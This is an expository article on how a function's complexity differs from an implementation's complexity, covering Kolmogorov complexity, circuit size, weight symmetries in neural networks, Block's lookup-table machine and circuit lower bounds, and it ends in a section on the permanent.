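# Function complexity and implementation complexity

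## What is the difference between a function's complexity and an implementation's complexity?

A function is a rule that assigns an output to every input. An implementation is a particular thing that carries out the rule, such as a program, a circuit of logic gates, or a neural network with fixed weights. Many implementations can compute the same function, and they can differ greatly in size and in how they work. "How complex is it?" can therefore mean either how complicated the rule is, regardless of what computes it, or how complicated a particular implementation is. In computer science, algorithmic information theory measures complexity by program length, and circuit complexity theory measures it by the number of gates. The distinction matters in practice in machine learning, because training adjusts an implementation (the weights) while the training data constrain only the outputs, and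 it is easy to confuse the two meanings when arguing about what training tends to produce.

### One function, several implementations

Addition modulo 113 is a small example. The function adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and returns the remainder after division by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and the function's truth table lists the answer for each pair in a fixed order, which specifies the function completely. Each answer is one of 113 values and takes log2(113) ≈ 6.82 bits to record, so the whole table takes about 87,000 bits.

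A program can do the same job in one line. The Python expression `lambda a,b:(a+b)%113` is 20 characters long, or 160 bits at eight bits per character.

A neural network can do it too. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind language models, on 30% of the pairs, and it then answered nearly all the rest correctly. It has roughly 227,000 weights, calculated from its stated dimensions. (*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) gives about 220,000 for a nearly identical network on modulus 97.) At 32 bits per weight, that is over seven million bits, more than eighty times the size of the table. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) repeated the training from five random starting points and got five networks with different weights that all compute the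 same function, since each is correct on all 12,769 pairs.

The five networks compute a single function if the output is the answer. But each network produces 113 scores, one for each possible remainder, and its answer is the remainder with the highest score. Five networks that give the same answers will almost certainly differ in some of their scores, so they compute five functions if the scores are the output. The formal definition allows either choice. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) define two computable functions as equal when they have the same domain and give the same output at every point of it. They also note that one may append a system's internal states to its output and treat the result as a new function, in which case systems with different internal states compute different functions. Anyone comparing a function with its implementations therefore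 has to decide first what counts as output.

### The shortest program

The standard measure of a function's complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin reached the idea independently, in papers of 1964, 1965 and 1966, as Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) recount in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, and it usually goes by the name of Kolmogorov complexity. Its first use was for strings of bits. Fix a universal machine U, meaning a computer that can run any program in some general-purpose language. The complexity of a string x is then

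K_U(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x },

the length of the shortest program p that prints x and halts. For a function f the program has to accept inputs:

K_U(f) = min { length(p) : U(p, x) = f(x) for every input x }.

*Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* (2019) defines the complexity of a computable function in essentially this way. When the function has a finite table, the two definitions nearly agree. Raviv (2013), in *Truth Table Minimization of Computational Models*, connects them by treating a string as the truth table of a function and having a program output one entry at a time. Adding a loop to a program that computes f makes it print the whole table, and adding a lookup instruction to a program that prints the table makes it compute f. These additions take a fixed number of bits, plus a few for the size of the table.

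No function needs a program much longer than its table, because the program can contain the table. A function that takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and returns a third therefore needs a program of at most about 87,000 bits plus a constant. Most such functions need a program about that long, though addition is an exception. There are fewer than 2^n programs shorter than n bits, so at most about one function in a thousand can have a program more than ten bits shorter than its table.

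The definition plainly depends on U. Under the *invariance theorem* the dependence costs no more than a constant: for any two universal machines U and V there is a number c such that

|K_U(f) − K_V(f)| ≤ c for every function f.

Since U is universal, it can run an interpreter for V's language. Adding that interpreter to the front of any program for V gives a program for U that does the same thing and is longer by exactly the interpreter's length, which does not depend on f. The same argument works with U and V exchanged. If programs take inputs rather than only print, the language must accept such a prefix and still pass the inputs through. *Short lists with short programs for functions* (2014) uses languages of this kind and calls them "optimal Gödel numberings", a term due to the mathematician Claus-Peter Schnorr.

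The constant c matters little for very long strings, but *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012), which compares c to the length of a compiler, notes that it has a large effect on short ones. For example, a language with a one-symbol instruction for addition modulo 113 would give that function a complexity of a few bits, while the sparest languages might need hundreds, so nobody should quote K of this function to the bit. Kolmogorov expected complexities to differ between reasonable machines by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, which would make the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* a definite number for practical purposes. If he was right, the complexity of modular addition is far below the 87,000 bits of its table in any sensible language, and the subscript U can usually be omitted.

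### Why no program computes K

The proof that no program can compute K adapts a paradox that Bertrand Russell credited to an Oxford librarian, G. G. Berry. The phrase "the smallest integer not definable in less than eleven words" defines that integer in ten words. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff give the version for programs. Suppose some program computes K. Then another program can take a number i, go through all strings in order of length, and print the first one whose complexity is greater than i. Call that string T(i), so K(T(i)) > i. But this program prints T(i) given only i, which takes about log2(i) bits to write down, so K(T(i)) ≤ log2(i) + c for some constant c. Therefore i < log2(i) + c, which is false when i is large.

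We can still approximate K from above. To do this, we run all programs in parallel, a few more steps of each per round, and record the shortest one that has produced the table so far. Its length never increases and eventually reaches K. In general, we can't tell when this has happened, because a shorter program that is still running may yet halt with the right answer. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) traces the obstacle to this halting problem. Functions with infinitely many inputs are harder still, because no finite amount of running can confirm that a program is right on all of them. In practice, arguments therefore mostly use an upper bound on K(f), given by the length of any known program for f.

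### Gates and weights

A Boolean circuit is another kind of implementation. It takes a fixed number of input bits and passes them through gates, each of which computes a simple operation such as AND, OR, NOT or XOR (exclusive or) on one or two bits. A gate can use only the input bits and the results of earlier gates, so the circuit has no loops. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and the minimum circuit size of f is the size of the smallest circuit that computes f.

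For addition modulo 113, each number fits in seven bits, so a circuit has fourteen inputs and seven outputs. Schoolbook binary addition with carries takes 32 gates. Subtracting 113 takes at most 40 more, and another 22 select whichever of the two results lies between 0 and 112. The total is at most 94 gates, and a better design could probably use fewer. A very different circuit computes the same function by storing the whole addition table. It has a detector for each of the 12,769 input pairs, which outputs 1 only for that pair, and it combines the detectors' signals into the seven output bits. Each detector needs thirteen AND gates, so with the gates that combine the signals, this circuit has more than 166,000 gates.

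Unlike K, minimum circuit size is computable. Given the truth table, a program can try every circuit with one gate, then every circuit with two, and so on, checking each against the whole table. The search must end because a circuit with the table wired in always works. It is far too slow to be practical, and there are reasons to doubt that a fast method exists. Raviv reports an earlier result that if a method ran in time polynomial in the table's length, no pseudorandom functions could be computed by circuits of modest size, which would undermine almost all modern cryptography.

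In a neural network the architecture fixes the wiring and the weights fill in the numbers. Each setting of the weights yields a function, and the parameter-function map is the map that takes the weights to that function. The obvious measure of size is the number of weights, or the number of bits needed to store them. It is a blunt one. Every setting of the weights in a given architecture has the same count, so the count cannot separate a network that adds from one that has memorised random answers, and a finer measure has to look at the values of the weights. (A warning about vocabulary: researchers who take networks apart also speak of "circuits", and mean the parts of a trained network that jointly perform some task. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) uses the word in that sense when it notes that many circuits can implement a single algorithm.)

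### Four quantities

Discussions of "complexity" often run together four quantities, two of which belong to the function and two to the implementation.

| Quantity | Belongs to | For addition modulo 113 |
|---|---|---|
| K(f) | the function | far below 87,000 bits; the exact value depends on the language |
| Minimum circuit size of f | the function | at most 94 gates |
| Length of this program | the implementation | 160 bits for the one-line program; over 87,000 for a program that stores the table |
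| Size of this circuit or network | the implementation | 94 gates for the adder; over 166,000 for the wired-in table; about 227,000 weights for the transformer |

Padding makes an implementation larger without changing the function it computes. Adding a comment of a million characters to the one-line program increases its length by eight million bits but leaves K(f) unchanged. Some padding is harder to spot. A programmer could insert the instruction "if a² + b² leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, return 0". A square leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 4, so the sum of two squares never leaves 3 and the condition is never met. In a circuit, two NOT gates in a row on an output wire cancel out, and a designer can add any number of such pairs. Similarly, a network can have any number of extra hidden units whose outgoing weights are zero. Implementations of f therefore have no maximum size,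 but they do have a minimum. A program for f in U's language has length at least K_U(f), and a circuit for f has at least as many gates as the smallest circuit that computes f.

The complexity of a function f, written K(f), is defined as the length of the shortest program that computes f. That program is itself an implementation, so the definition doesn't support treating K(f) as a property f has independently of any implementation. Comparing a function's complexity with an implementation's complexity means comparing the shortest possible implementation with the one at hand.

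Evidence therefore runs in one direction only. A short program in hand proves that the function is simple. A long program in hand proves nothing about the function, since a shorter one may exist that nobody has found. And a proof that f is simple leaves it open whether a given implementation of f is simple, as the transformer with its 227,000 weights illustrates. Shortest programs are elusive in general: *On approximate decidability of minimal programs* (2014) starts from the observation that any reasonable programming system can code a computable function in many ways, while no procedure reliably finds the shortest code. (Why the codes are so many is a subject of its own.)

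The same asymmetry appears at a larger scale in large models. Suzuki and Wang treat the source code and weights of an open model as a complete and exact description of its behaviour. For a model with seven billion weights at eight bits each, the weights alone take 56 billion bits, while a person reading for a year without stopping could read about four billion. Those 56 billion bits plus the code are an upper bound on the K of the function the model computes. Their main theorem gives a reason to think the true value isn't tiny, at least for a good model of a complicated world. If the outputs that the model has to predict have high Kolmogorov complexity given the inputs, then either the model predicts poorly or every exact description of its behaviour is long. This lower bound applies to the function itself, not just to the weights, though they concede that nobody can expect to calculate it.

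### Block's lookup-table machine

The distinction also has a philosophical version that predates most work on neural networks. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the view that intelligence is only the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types. This view descends from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge converses by teletype with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which.

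Block's counterexample is a machine that stores conversations. Only finitely many strings of sentences are short enough to type within an hour, so a large team of programmers could in principle list all those in which one party's contributions make sense, perhaps by writing down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at each point. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, it looks for conversations that begin with A, B, C, and so on. In a second design, the programmers store a tree with exactly one reply to each thing the judge might say. With no random choice, this machine is strictly a lookup table, a fixed function from the conversation so far to the next sentence. The machine can converse sensibly for an hour, yet according to Block it "has the intelligence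 of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

If a person and the tree gave the same reply to every possible conversation, they would compute the same function, so K(f) and any other measure of the function would be the same for both. Block admits that he has not quite shown that the machine could match a real person reply for reply, though he suggests that the programmers could work from a complete psychological theory of Aunt Bertha.

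The natural objection is that the machine would be too large. Block estimates that it would need 10^1500 strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe, roughly assuming a hundred sentences an hour and 10^15 meaningful sentences to choose from. He answers that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is challenging a claim about what intelligence *is*. His answer seems right for that purpose. The objection concerns the implementation, and the example is meant "to substitute memory for intelligence".

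Some of Block's critics wanted to build the objection into the definition of intelligence. They defined it as the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion in the resources required, a view the philosopher Daniel Dennett pressed on Block. Block replied that this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on internal processing. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later rejoinder, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour counts against it, not the nature of its processes. The machine would then be judged by its function again, rather than its implementation. This does not affect the mathematical fact behind the example, that any function with finitely many inputs can be written as a table.

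Block also doubted that implementations of the same function differ internally only in size. He imagined a computer that stores the position and velocity of every particle in a person's body and repeatedly solves the same equations to work out what the person would type. This machine needs no table of conversations, and a longer conversation only requires more rounds of the same calculation. He thought it was still arguably unintelligent, though he did not finish the argument for this. If he is right, two implementations can compute the same function, both avoid the combinatorial explosion, and still differ in a way that program length does not measure.

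## Why do so many implementations compute the same function?

Block's two machines would type the same replies, one by looking them up and the other by solving equations. Most implementations of the same function differ in more trivial ways. For example, one may contain an instruction that never runs, or list the same parts in a different order. Both kinds of difference add to a function's implementation set, which is all the programs, circuits or weight settings that compute it. The set's size depends on the language or architecture, and often on the function too.

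### Programs

The million-character comment added to the one-line adder is an instance of the *padding lemma*. Every computable function has infinitely many programs, and a simple procedure can produce as many as needed from any one of them.

Other pairs of programs differ in method. One program adds the whole numbers from 1 to n in a loop, another returns n(n+1)/2, and it takes a short proof to show that they agree for every n. No general procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. Suppose one could. Take any program q and any input x, and write a third program r that ignores its own input, runs q on x, discards the result and returns 0. Then r computes the same function as the program "return 0" if q halts on x, and never returns anything if q runs forever. Comparing r with "return 0" would therefore settle whether q halts on x, but Alan Turing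 proved in 1936 that no program can settle this in every case.

*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result from equality to other properties that depend only on the function a program computes, such as "returns 0 on input 7" or "computes addition modulo 113". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide, for all programs, which of them have it. The proof is nearly the same, except that r runs q on x and then behaves like some program that has the property. (If programs that never halt already have the property, r should behave like one that lacks it.) The theorem does not cover properties of the implementation, and some of these are easy to check, such as a program's length or whether it contains a loop.

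The theorem only limits procedures that must work for every program. If two programs have finitely many possible inputs and are known to halt on all of them, comparing their input-output tables shows whether they compute the same function. This works for any two circuits, although each extra input bit doubles the number of rows.

Richard Friedberg showed in 1958 that there are languages without this redundancy, in which every computable function has exactly one program. However, no compiler can translate an ordinary language into one of these. Such a compiler would turn two ordinary programs into the same program exactly when they computed the same function, so it could be used to decide whether any two programs compute the same function, which is impossible.

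### Reordering, flipping and rescaling

Neural networks have redundancies of their own, and a very small network is enough to see them. Take one input x and two hidden units that apply tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1:

f(x) = 2·tanh(3x + 1) + 5·tanh(x − 4).

The first unit, 2·tanh(3x + 1), has incoming weight 3, bias 1 and outgoing weight 2. Listing the units in the other order changes the list of weights but not the sum. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the first term can also be written as −2·tanh(−3x − 1), and the second unit's signs can be flipped in the same way. Two orders and four sign patterns give eight settings of the weights for the same function. With h hidden units there are h! orders and 2^h sign patterns, which give h!·2^h settings. That is about 3.7 billion for ten units and about 10^188 for a hundred.

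There are no further settings if the network is *irreducible*, meaning that no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. Héctor Sussmann proved this in 1992 for networks with one hidden layer. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) lists his paper among the early work on when a function determines the weights of the network that computes it. Deeper tanh networks are similar. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) reports an earlier result that the identity tanh(t) = −tanh(−t) is their only source of redundancy, so each symmetry changes only one layer at a time.

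Many modern networks use the ReLU instead, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Flipping signs no longer preserves the function, but rescaling does. For any a > 0, ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z), so one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a and its outgoing weights by 1/a. For example, 2·ReLU(3x + 1), ReLU(6x + 2) and 20·ReLU(0.3x + 0.1) are the same function of x. The equivalent settings now form a continuum, because each hidden unit has a scaling factor that can vary freely, and the h hidden units can still be arranged in h! orders. The transformer that learned addition modulo 113 has 512 ReLU units in its hidden layer, which can be arranged in about 10^1166 orders. Even if five training runs learned exactly the same hidden units, they would almost certainly end with different weights.

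Rescaling accounts for only a small part of a network's freedom to vary its weights, however. Grillo and Montúfar proved that if the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, the space of functions an architecture can compute has dimension equal to the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 units and ten outputs has 669,706 weights and biases. Rescaling accounts for 1,024 of these, one per hidden unit, so the space of functions has 668,682 dimensions.

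### Dead, duplicate and cancelling units

Things change when a network has more units than the function needs. Consider tanh(x) in the same two-unit architecture, which has seven adjustable numbers if we include a bias added to the output. One unit can do the whole job, and there are several ways to neutralise the other:

- It can be dead, with outgoing weight 0. Its incoming weight and bias are then free, which gives a whole plane of settings.
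- It can be constant, with incoming weight 0. The output bias subtracts whatever constant it contributes, so its own bias and outgoing weight are free.
- It can be a duplicate. Both units compute tanh(x), and their outgoing weights can be any pair that sums to 1, such as 0.3 and 0.7, or 4 and −3.

With a third unit, the two spare units can also cancel each other. For example, both could compute tanh(5x − 2), with outgoing weights 1 and −1. Any other values would work in place of 5 and −2, as long as both units use the same ones. In the two-unit architecture, f needs both units and has eight settings, while tanh(x) has infinitely many.

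The sets of implementations also differ in shape. The eight settings for f are isolated points, so moving from one to another requires a jump. For tanh(x), the units can swap roles gradually while the network keeps computing tanh(x). If the second unit starts dead, its incoming weight and bias can change until they match the first unit's. The outgoing weight can then shift gradually from the first unit to the second, until the first is dead.

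Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, writes out these moves for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and notes that they apply to one-layer networks with almost any activation function. Merging the duplicates, removing the dead and constant units, and rescaling and sorting the rest yields a standard form for each network. In a tanh network, the number of units left at the end is the fewest that the function needs. With ReLU it may not be. The four-unit network

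ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y)

has no dead, constant or duplicate unit, yet it computes x + y, for which the two units in ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) are enough. The culprit is the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, which has no counterpart for tanh.

### Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks

The same identity can relate two networks of equal size. Ramakrishnan gives this pair, each with two inputs and three hidden units:

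ReLU(x + y − 2) + ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(−y − 1) − 6

ReLU(−x − y + 2) + ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(y + 1) − 10

The second network flips the sign inside every unit of the first. By the identity, each flip subtracts the unit's original expression from the output. These expressions add up to (x + y − 2) + (−x − 1) + (−y − 1) = −4, so the flips raise the output by 4 everywhere, and lowering the output bias from −6 to −10 cancels this. The two networks therefore agree at every input, including (0, 0), where both return −6, and (3, 0), where both return −5. Even so, no reordering or rescaling turns one network into the other.

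This is a *hidden symmetry*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick's term for any equivalence beyond those two (*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, 2023). It depends on a coincidence, since slightly changing one incoming weight would stop the x's from cancelling. Such coincidences are exceptional in networks with one hidden layer. Ramakrishnan proved that in these networks the settings with no hidden symmetry are dense, meaning that there is one arbitrarily close to any setting, and that sign flips of this kind are the only symmetries besides the ones already described.

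The graph of a deeper ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, and each crease marks where some unit switches on or off. With two inputs, the creases of first-layer units are straight lines, while a later unit's crease bends wherever it crosses the crease of a unit in an earlier layer. Rolnick and Kording (2020) used these bends to work out which crease belongs to which layer, then reconstructed the weights up to reordering and rescaling of the units. Their method requires that the creases of units in neighbouring layers cross and that the crossings be visible in the network's output.

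Later papers identified architectures that have at least some settings without hidden symmetries. Phuong and Lampert (2020) found such settings for networks whose layers never get wider, and Grigsby and colleagues found them for networks with no layer narrower than the input. Grillo and Montúfar now cover every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two. In each case the settings fill a region of positive volume. The three-unit pair is a counterexample to a lemma that Grigsby and colleagues meant to exclude hidden symmetries, because it satisfies the lemma's conditions. Grillo and Montúfar recover the conclusion by adding a condition that rules out this sort of cancellation and that almost all settings meet.

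Hidden symmetries are still not rare in deep networks, where they also occupy a region of positive volume. Grigsby and colleagues describe several ways in which they arise. A unit in the second hidden layer or later receives only inputs that are zero or positive, so if its weights and bias are all negative, it never switches on, and small changes to them don't affect the function. With ten incoming weights and random signs, this happens to at least one unit in 2,048. Two units in neighbouring layers may also never be on together. The weight between them then has no effect, because for every input at least one of the two units outputs zero.

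Experiments on randomly initialised networks estimated how common hidden symmetries are by counting the independent directions in which a network's function changes when its weights change slightly. A count below the maximum indicates hidden symmetry. The probability that a network had no hidden symmetry fell towards 0 as networks got deeper and rose towards 1 as the width and the number of inputs grew together.

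A ReLU network can have extra freedom even when it needs all its units. Grillo and Montúfar construct networks with two units in the last hidden layer that are on for every input, so that together they act as a linear map. If W holds their incoming weights and biases and V their outgoing weights, the function depends only on the product VW, so replacing W by MW and V by VM⁻¹ leaves it unchanged for any invertible 2 × 2 matrix M close to the identity. M has four free entries, and ordinary rescaling accounts for two of these dimensions, which leaves two extra. Yet no network with fewer units in any of the layers computes the same function. Such networks fill an open region in every architecture with at least two hidden layers, at least four units in the last of them, and width at least two elsewhere. So Sussmann's rule for one-layer tanh networks, that a network with no superfluous units has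 only the obvious symmetries, doesn't hold for these ReLU networks.

Some symmetries arise only from several layers together. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) construct networks that have hidden symmetries even though each pair of consecutive layers has none. They also found that, at least for weights without special coincidences, every equivalent network shares a first-layer crease if some second-layer unit is on anywhere along it. If none is, the second layer hides the crease. For a class of networks with two hidden layers, this analysis leads to a complete description of the equivalent settings and a polynomial-time test of whether two settings compute the same function. By Rice's theorem, no such test exists for programs in general. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* gives a complete set of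 symmetries for ReLU networks of any depth, using a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1.

### Even and uneven redundancy

Having many implementations doesn't by itself make a function more likely to be chosen. If every function had 3.7 billion implementations, picking an implementation at random would be the same as picking a function at random. Reordering units and flipping signs multiply the number of implementations by the same factor, h!·2^h, for every function that needs all h of a network's units, so they don't favour any of these functions over the others. Rescaling likewise gives each of these functions one adjustable scale per unit, although the total probability of the rescaled implementations depends on how one draws the weights.

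Spare hidden units give a function a very large number of implementations. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) count these in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* for networks whose weights can take only Q values, including zero. Suppose a network has d inputs, h hidden units, one output and no biases, and a smaller network with only k hidden units computes the function. The larger network can compute it too if it copies those k units and sets the outgoing weights of the other h − k to zero. Each of these spare units has d incoming weights, which can take any of the Q values without changing the function, so the function has at least Q^(d(h−k)) implementations.

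With ten inputs, twenty tanh units and fifteen allowed values placed symmetrically around zero, a function that five units can compute has at least 15^150 implementations, or about 10^176. A function that needs all twenty has 20!·2^20, about 2.6 × 10^24. (This takes the network's numerical output as the function. Buzaglo and colleagues study classifiers, which keep only its sign, and that merges many functions into one.)

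The unevenness also depends on how the architecture is written down. In an ordinary deep network, each useful unit needs a zero weight from every spare unit in the layer below, or the spare unit's output would affect it. A common design avoids this by giving each unit an extra scaling factor. Setting a spare unit's scaling factor and bias to zero makes its output zero, so the weights into and out of it can take any value. Suppose a network has ten inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output, and a function needs only ten units per hidden layer. By the formulas of Buzaglo and colleagues, fixing 1,221 of the ordinary network's 11,301 parameters is enough to guarantee the function. With scaling factors, fixing 612 of 11,502 is enough.

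Programs can have uneven redundancy for the same reason. Every computable function has infinitely many programs, so we have to compare functions by counting their programs at a fixed length. Buzaglo and colleagues imagine a language in which every description is a string of C bits and the machine ignores whatever follows the first "END". If a description takes 100 bits including its "END", the remaining C − 100 bits are padding, and 2^(C−100) strings begin with it. For a description ten bits longer, the number of strings is 1,024 times smaller. The argument that a uniform draw of implementations favours simple functions starts from this difference.

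The effect disappears if the language forbids the padding. Suppose valid strings must stop at their first "END", can have any length up to C, and all describe different functions. Each function then has one implementation, and a uniform draw is equally likely to select any function, however short or long its implementation is.

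## How far apart can a short description and the smallest circuit be?

K(f) and minimum circuit size both measure a function's smallest implementation, the first in program bits and the second in gates. A function with a small circuit always has a short description, but some functions with short descriptions need circuits almost as large as the length of the truth table allows.

### From a small circuit to a short program

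To write a circuit down, number its n inputs and s gates, then list what each gate does and where its two signals come from. There are 16 possible operations on two bits, and each signal comes from one of at most n + s places, so there are at most 16(n + s)² possible entries for a gate. If the last gate on the list gives the output, the whole circuit takes about

s·log2(16(n + s)²) bits.

A fixed program can read such a list and run the circuit, so the list and that program together compute f. K(f) is therefore at most this number plus a constant and a few bits to specify n and s.

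The 94-gate adder for modulus 113 has fourteen inputs, so describing each gate takes about 17.5 bits. With a few dozen more bits to mark the seven outputs, the full description takes about 1,700 bits. This is ten times the length of the one-line Python program and a fiftieth of the length of the table.

### Shannon's counting argument

In 1949 Claude Shannon showed by counting that most functions have no small circuit. A function with 20 input bits and one output bit has a truth table with 2^20 = 1,048,576 entries, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. A list of 30,000 gates takes 30,000 × log2(16 × 30,020²) bits, which is just under 1,012,419, so circuits of this size compute fewer than 2^1,012,419 functions. This count includes the functions computed by smaller circuits, because adding idle gates can bring any of them up to 30,000. Circuits with at most 30,000 gates therefore compute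 less than one in 2^36,000 of the functions, which is less than one in 10^10,000.

This count is too high because it includes the same circuit once for every way of numbering its gates. More careful counts raise the threshold to roughly 2^n/n gates, or about 52,000 for n = 20. Chen, Hirahara and Ren (2023) quote sharp lower and upper bounds in *Symmetric Exponential Time Requires Near-Maximum Circuit Size*. Most functions of n bits need at least (1 + log n/n − O(1/n))·2^n/n gates, and no function needs more than (1 + 3 log n/n + O(1/n))·2^n/n. Here O(1/n) stands for a term that shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by n. The minimum circuit size of almost all functions is therefore close to the largest possible.

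A circuit for any function of 20 bits can have fewer gates than the function's table has entries. There are 65,536 functions of four bits, and a circuit can compute all of them on the last four inputs with at most one gate each, by building the complicated ones out of simpler ones. The other sixteen inputs control a tree of 65,535 selectors, each made of three gates, which picks out the right four-bit function. The total is about 262,000 gates, a quarter of the number of entries in the table. Cleverer sharing of gates brings the number down towards 2^n/n for a function of n bits.

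### A short program for a hard function

Shannon's argument doesn't identify any particular hard function, but a short program can:

1. Go through all tables of 1,048,576 bits in dictionary order, starting with the one that is all zeros.
2. Compare each table with the output of every circuit of at most 30,000 gates.
3. Print the first table that no circuit matches, and stop.

The counting argument guarantees that the program stops. The program fits easily into 1,000 characters of Python, or 8,000 bits. But every circuit for the function f that it finds has more than 30,000 gates, and listing those gates would take over a million bits.

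The table of f starts with more than 36,000 zeros. Fewer than 2^1,012,419 tables have circuits of the allowed size, so the search must find f within the first 2^1,012,419 tables, and every table that early in dictionary order starts with that many zeros. No computer could finish the search, so we can't compute the remaining million or so entries. A measure of description length that also counts running time would be larger for this program because its search takes so long.

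The gap widens quickly with n. If the program computes the gate limit from n instead of storing it, changing n from 20 to 100 makes the program one character longer but raises the number of gates that f requires above 10^27. The description grows like log n and the smallest circuit like 2^n/n, so no upper bound on circuit size in terms of K(f) alone can grow at a moderate rate.

The proof that no program computes K uses a similar search to reach a contradiction. This search doesn't lead to one, because minimum circuit size is computable and a function with a short program can still require a large circuit.

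### How explicit the hard functions have become

The first hard table in dictionary order is well defined, but it would be more informative to know how little computation is enough to pick out a hard table for each n. Complexity theorists measure this computation against the length of the table, 2^n. "Exponential time" here means 2^(cn) for some constant c, which is only polynomial in the length of the table.

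Ravi Kannan gave the first answer in 1982, and Peter Bro Miltersen, N. V. Vinodchandran and Osamu Watanabe improved it in 1999 with a better way to find the first hard table. Suppose a machine can get immediate answers to questions of the form "is there a table with this beginning such that every circuit of the allowed size gets some entry wrong?" It first checks whether any hard table begins with 0. It writes 0 if so and 1 otherwise, then chooses each remaining entry the same way. For n = 20 this takes about a million questions instead of a search through 2^1,012,419 tables. But each question is itself very hard, because it involves all possible completions of the table and all circuits.

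For more than twenty years nobody found a weaker kind of machine that was sufficient, until Chen and colleagues did so with *symmetric exponential time*. In this class, two rivals each give a verifier a proof, one arguing that f(x) = 1 and the other that f(x) = 0. The proofs may be up to 2^(cn) bits long, and the verifier has about that much time to check them. A function belongs to the class if, for every input x, the rival who is right has a proof that wins whatever the other submits. Chen and colleagues found such a function that needs circuits of at least 2^n/n gates for infinitely many n, but the verifier needs one extra bit of advice for each n, which records whether their method works at that length. Li (2023), in a paper also titled *Symmetric Exponential Time Requires Near-Maximum Circuit Size*, removed the advice and proved the bound for all but finitely many n.

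Both proofs start from the fact that a circuit of 2^n/n gates, if encoded efficiently, has a description at least one bit shorter than its truth table. The map from descriptions to tables must therefore miss some tables, and every table it misses is hard. Choosing a table at random finds a missed one at least half the time, but different runs find different tables. To define a function, the procedure has to arrive at the same table every time.

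A method by Oliver Korten does this for a map C that turns m bits into 2m bits. He also showed that the case of maps that add a single bit reduces to this one. Applying C to a string of m bits, splitting the result into halves, and repeating this on each half builds a binary tree. The method starts with a bottom row that contains every string of 2m bits. No string at the top leads to this row, because C has too few inputs to produce all of those strings. The method then works upwards, replacing each pair of neighbours with the first m-bit string that C turns into that pair. Eventually it reaches a pair for which no such string exists, so C never outputs that pair.

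Li changed the order of the work to finish the left part of each subtree, then the right part, then the node above them. A record of all the steps then has a short description, because one can store only the top values of a few complete subtrees and regenerate the rest with C. Two rivals can each submit such a record. If the records disagree, the verifier follows the disagreement down to the bottom row, where the correct values are known, and sees which record is wrong.

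Such functions are also typical of their class in a topological sense. In *Exponential-Size Circuit Complexity is Comeager in Symmetric Exponential Time*, Hitchcock (2026) considers a game in which two players take turns extending an infinite list of outputs, one for each input of each length. The second player wins if the resulting function needs large circuits, and can always win by filling the current length with zeros and then writing Li's hard table for the next. Functions with small circuits are therefore "meager", the topological term for a negligible set. Hitchcock leaves open the related probabilistic question of whether functions with polynomial-size circuits have measure zero in the class.

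Proven lower bounds on general Boolean circuits are much weaker for functions that an ordinary program computes quickly. *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) proves the bound in its title and cites a bound of 4n − O(log n) for an explicit function. For 20 inputs, the cited bound is at most 80 gates, while Shannon's argument gives tens of thousands for almost every function.

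### The permanent

A hard function found by diagonal search may seem contrived, but in November 2026 two natural functions with one-line definitions turned out to need more arithmetic than one might have hoped. The first is the permanent of an m × m matrix,

perm(A) = Σ_σ a_{1,σ(1)}·a_{2,σ(2)}·…·a_{m,σ(m)},

where σ runs over all ways of choosing one entry from each row and column. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign in front of half the terms. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13 × 13 matrix each sum has 13! terms, more than six billion.

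Gaussian elimination computes the determinant of an m × m matrix in about m³ operations, or a few thousand when m is 13. No comparable method works for the permanent in general. Herbert Ryser's 1963 formula is still about the best, and it takes on the order of m·2^m operations. If anything, the determinant has the longer definition, because it has to specify the sign of each term.

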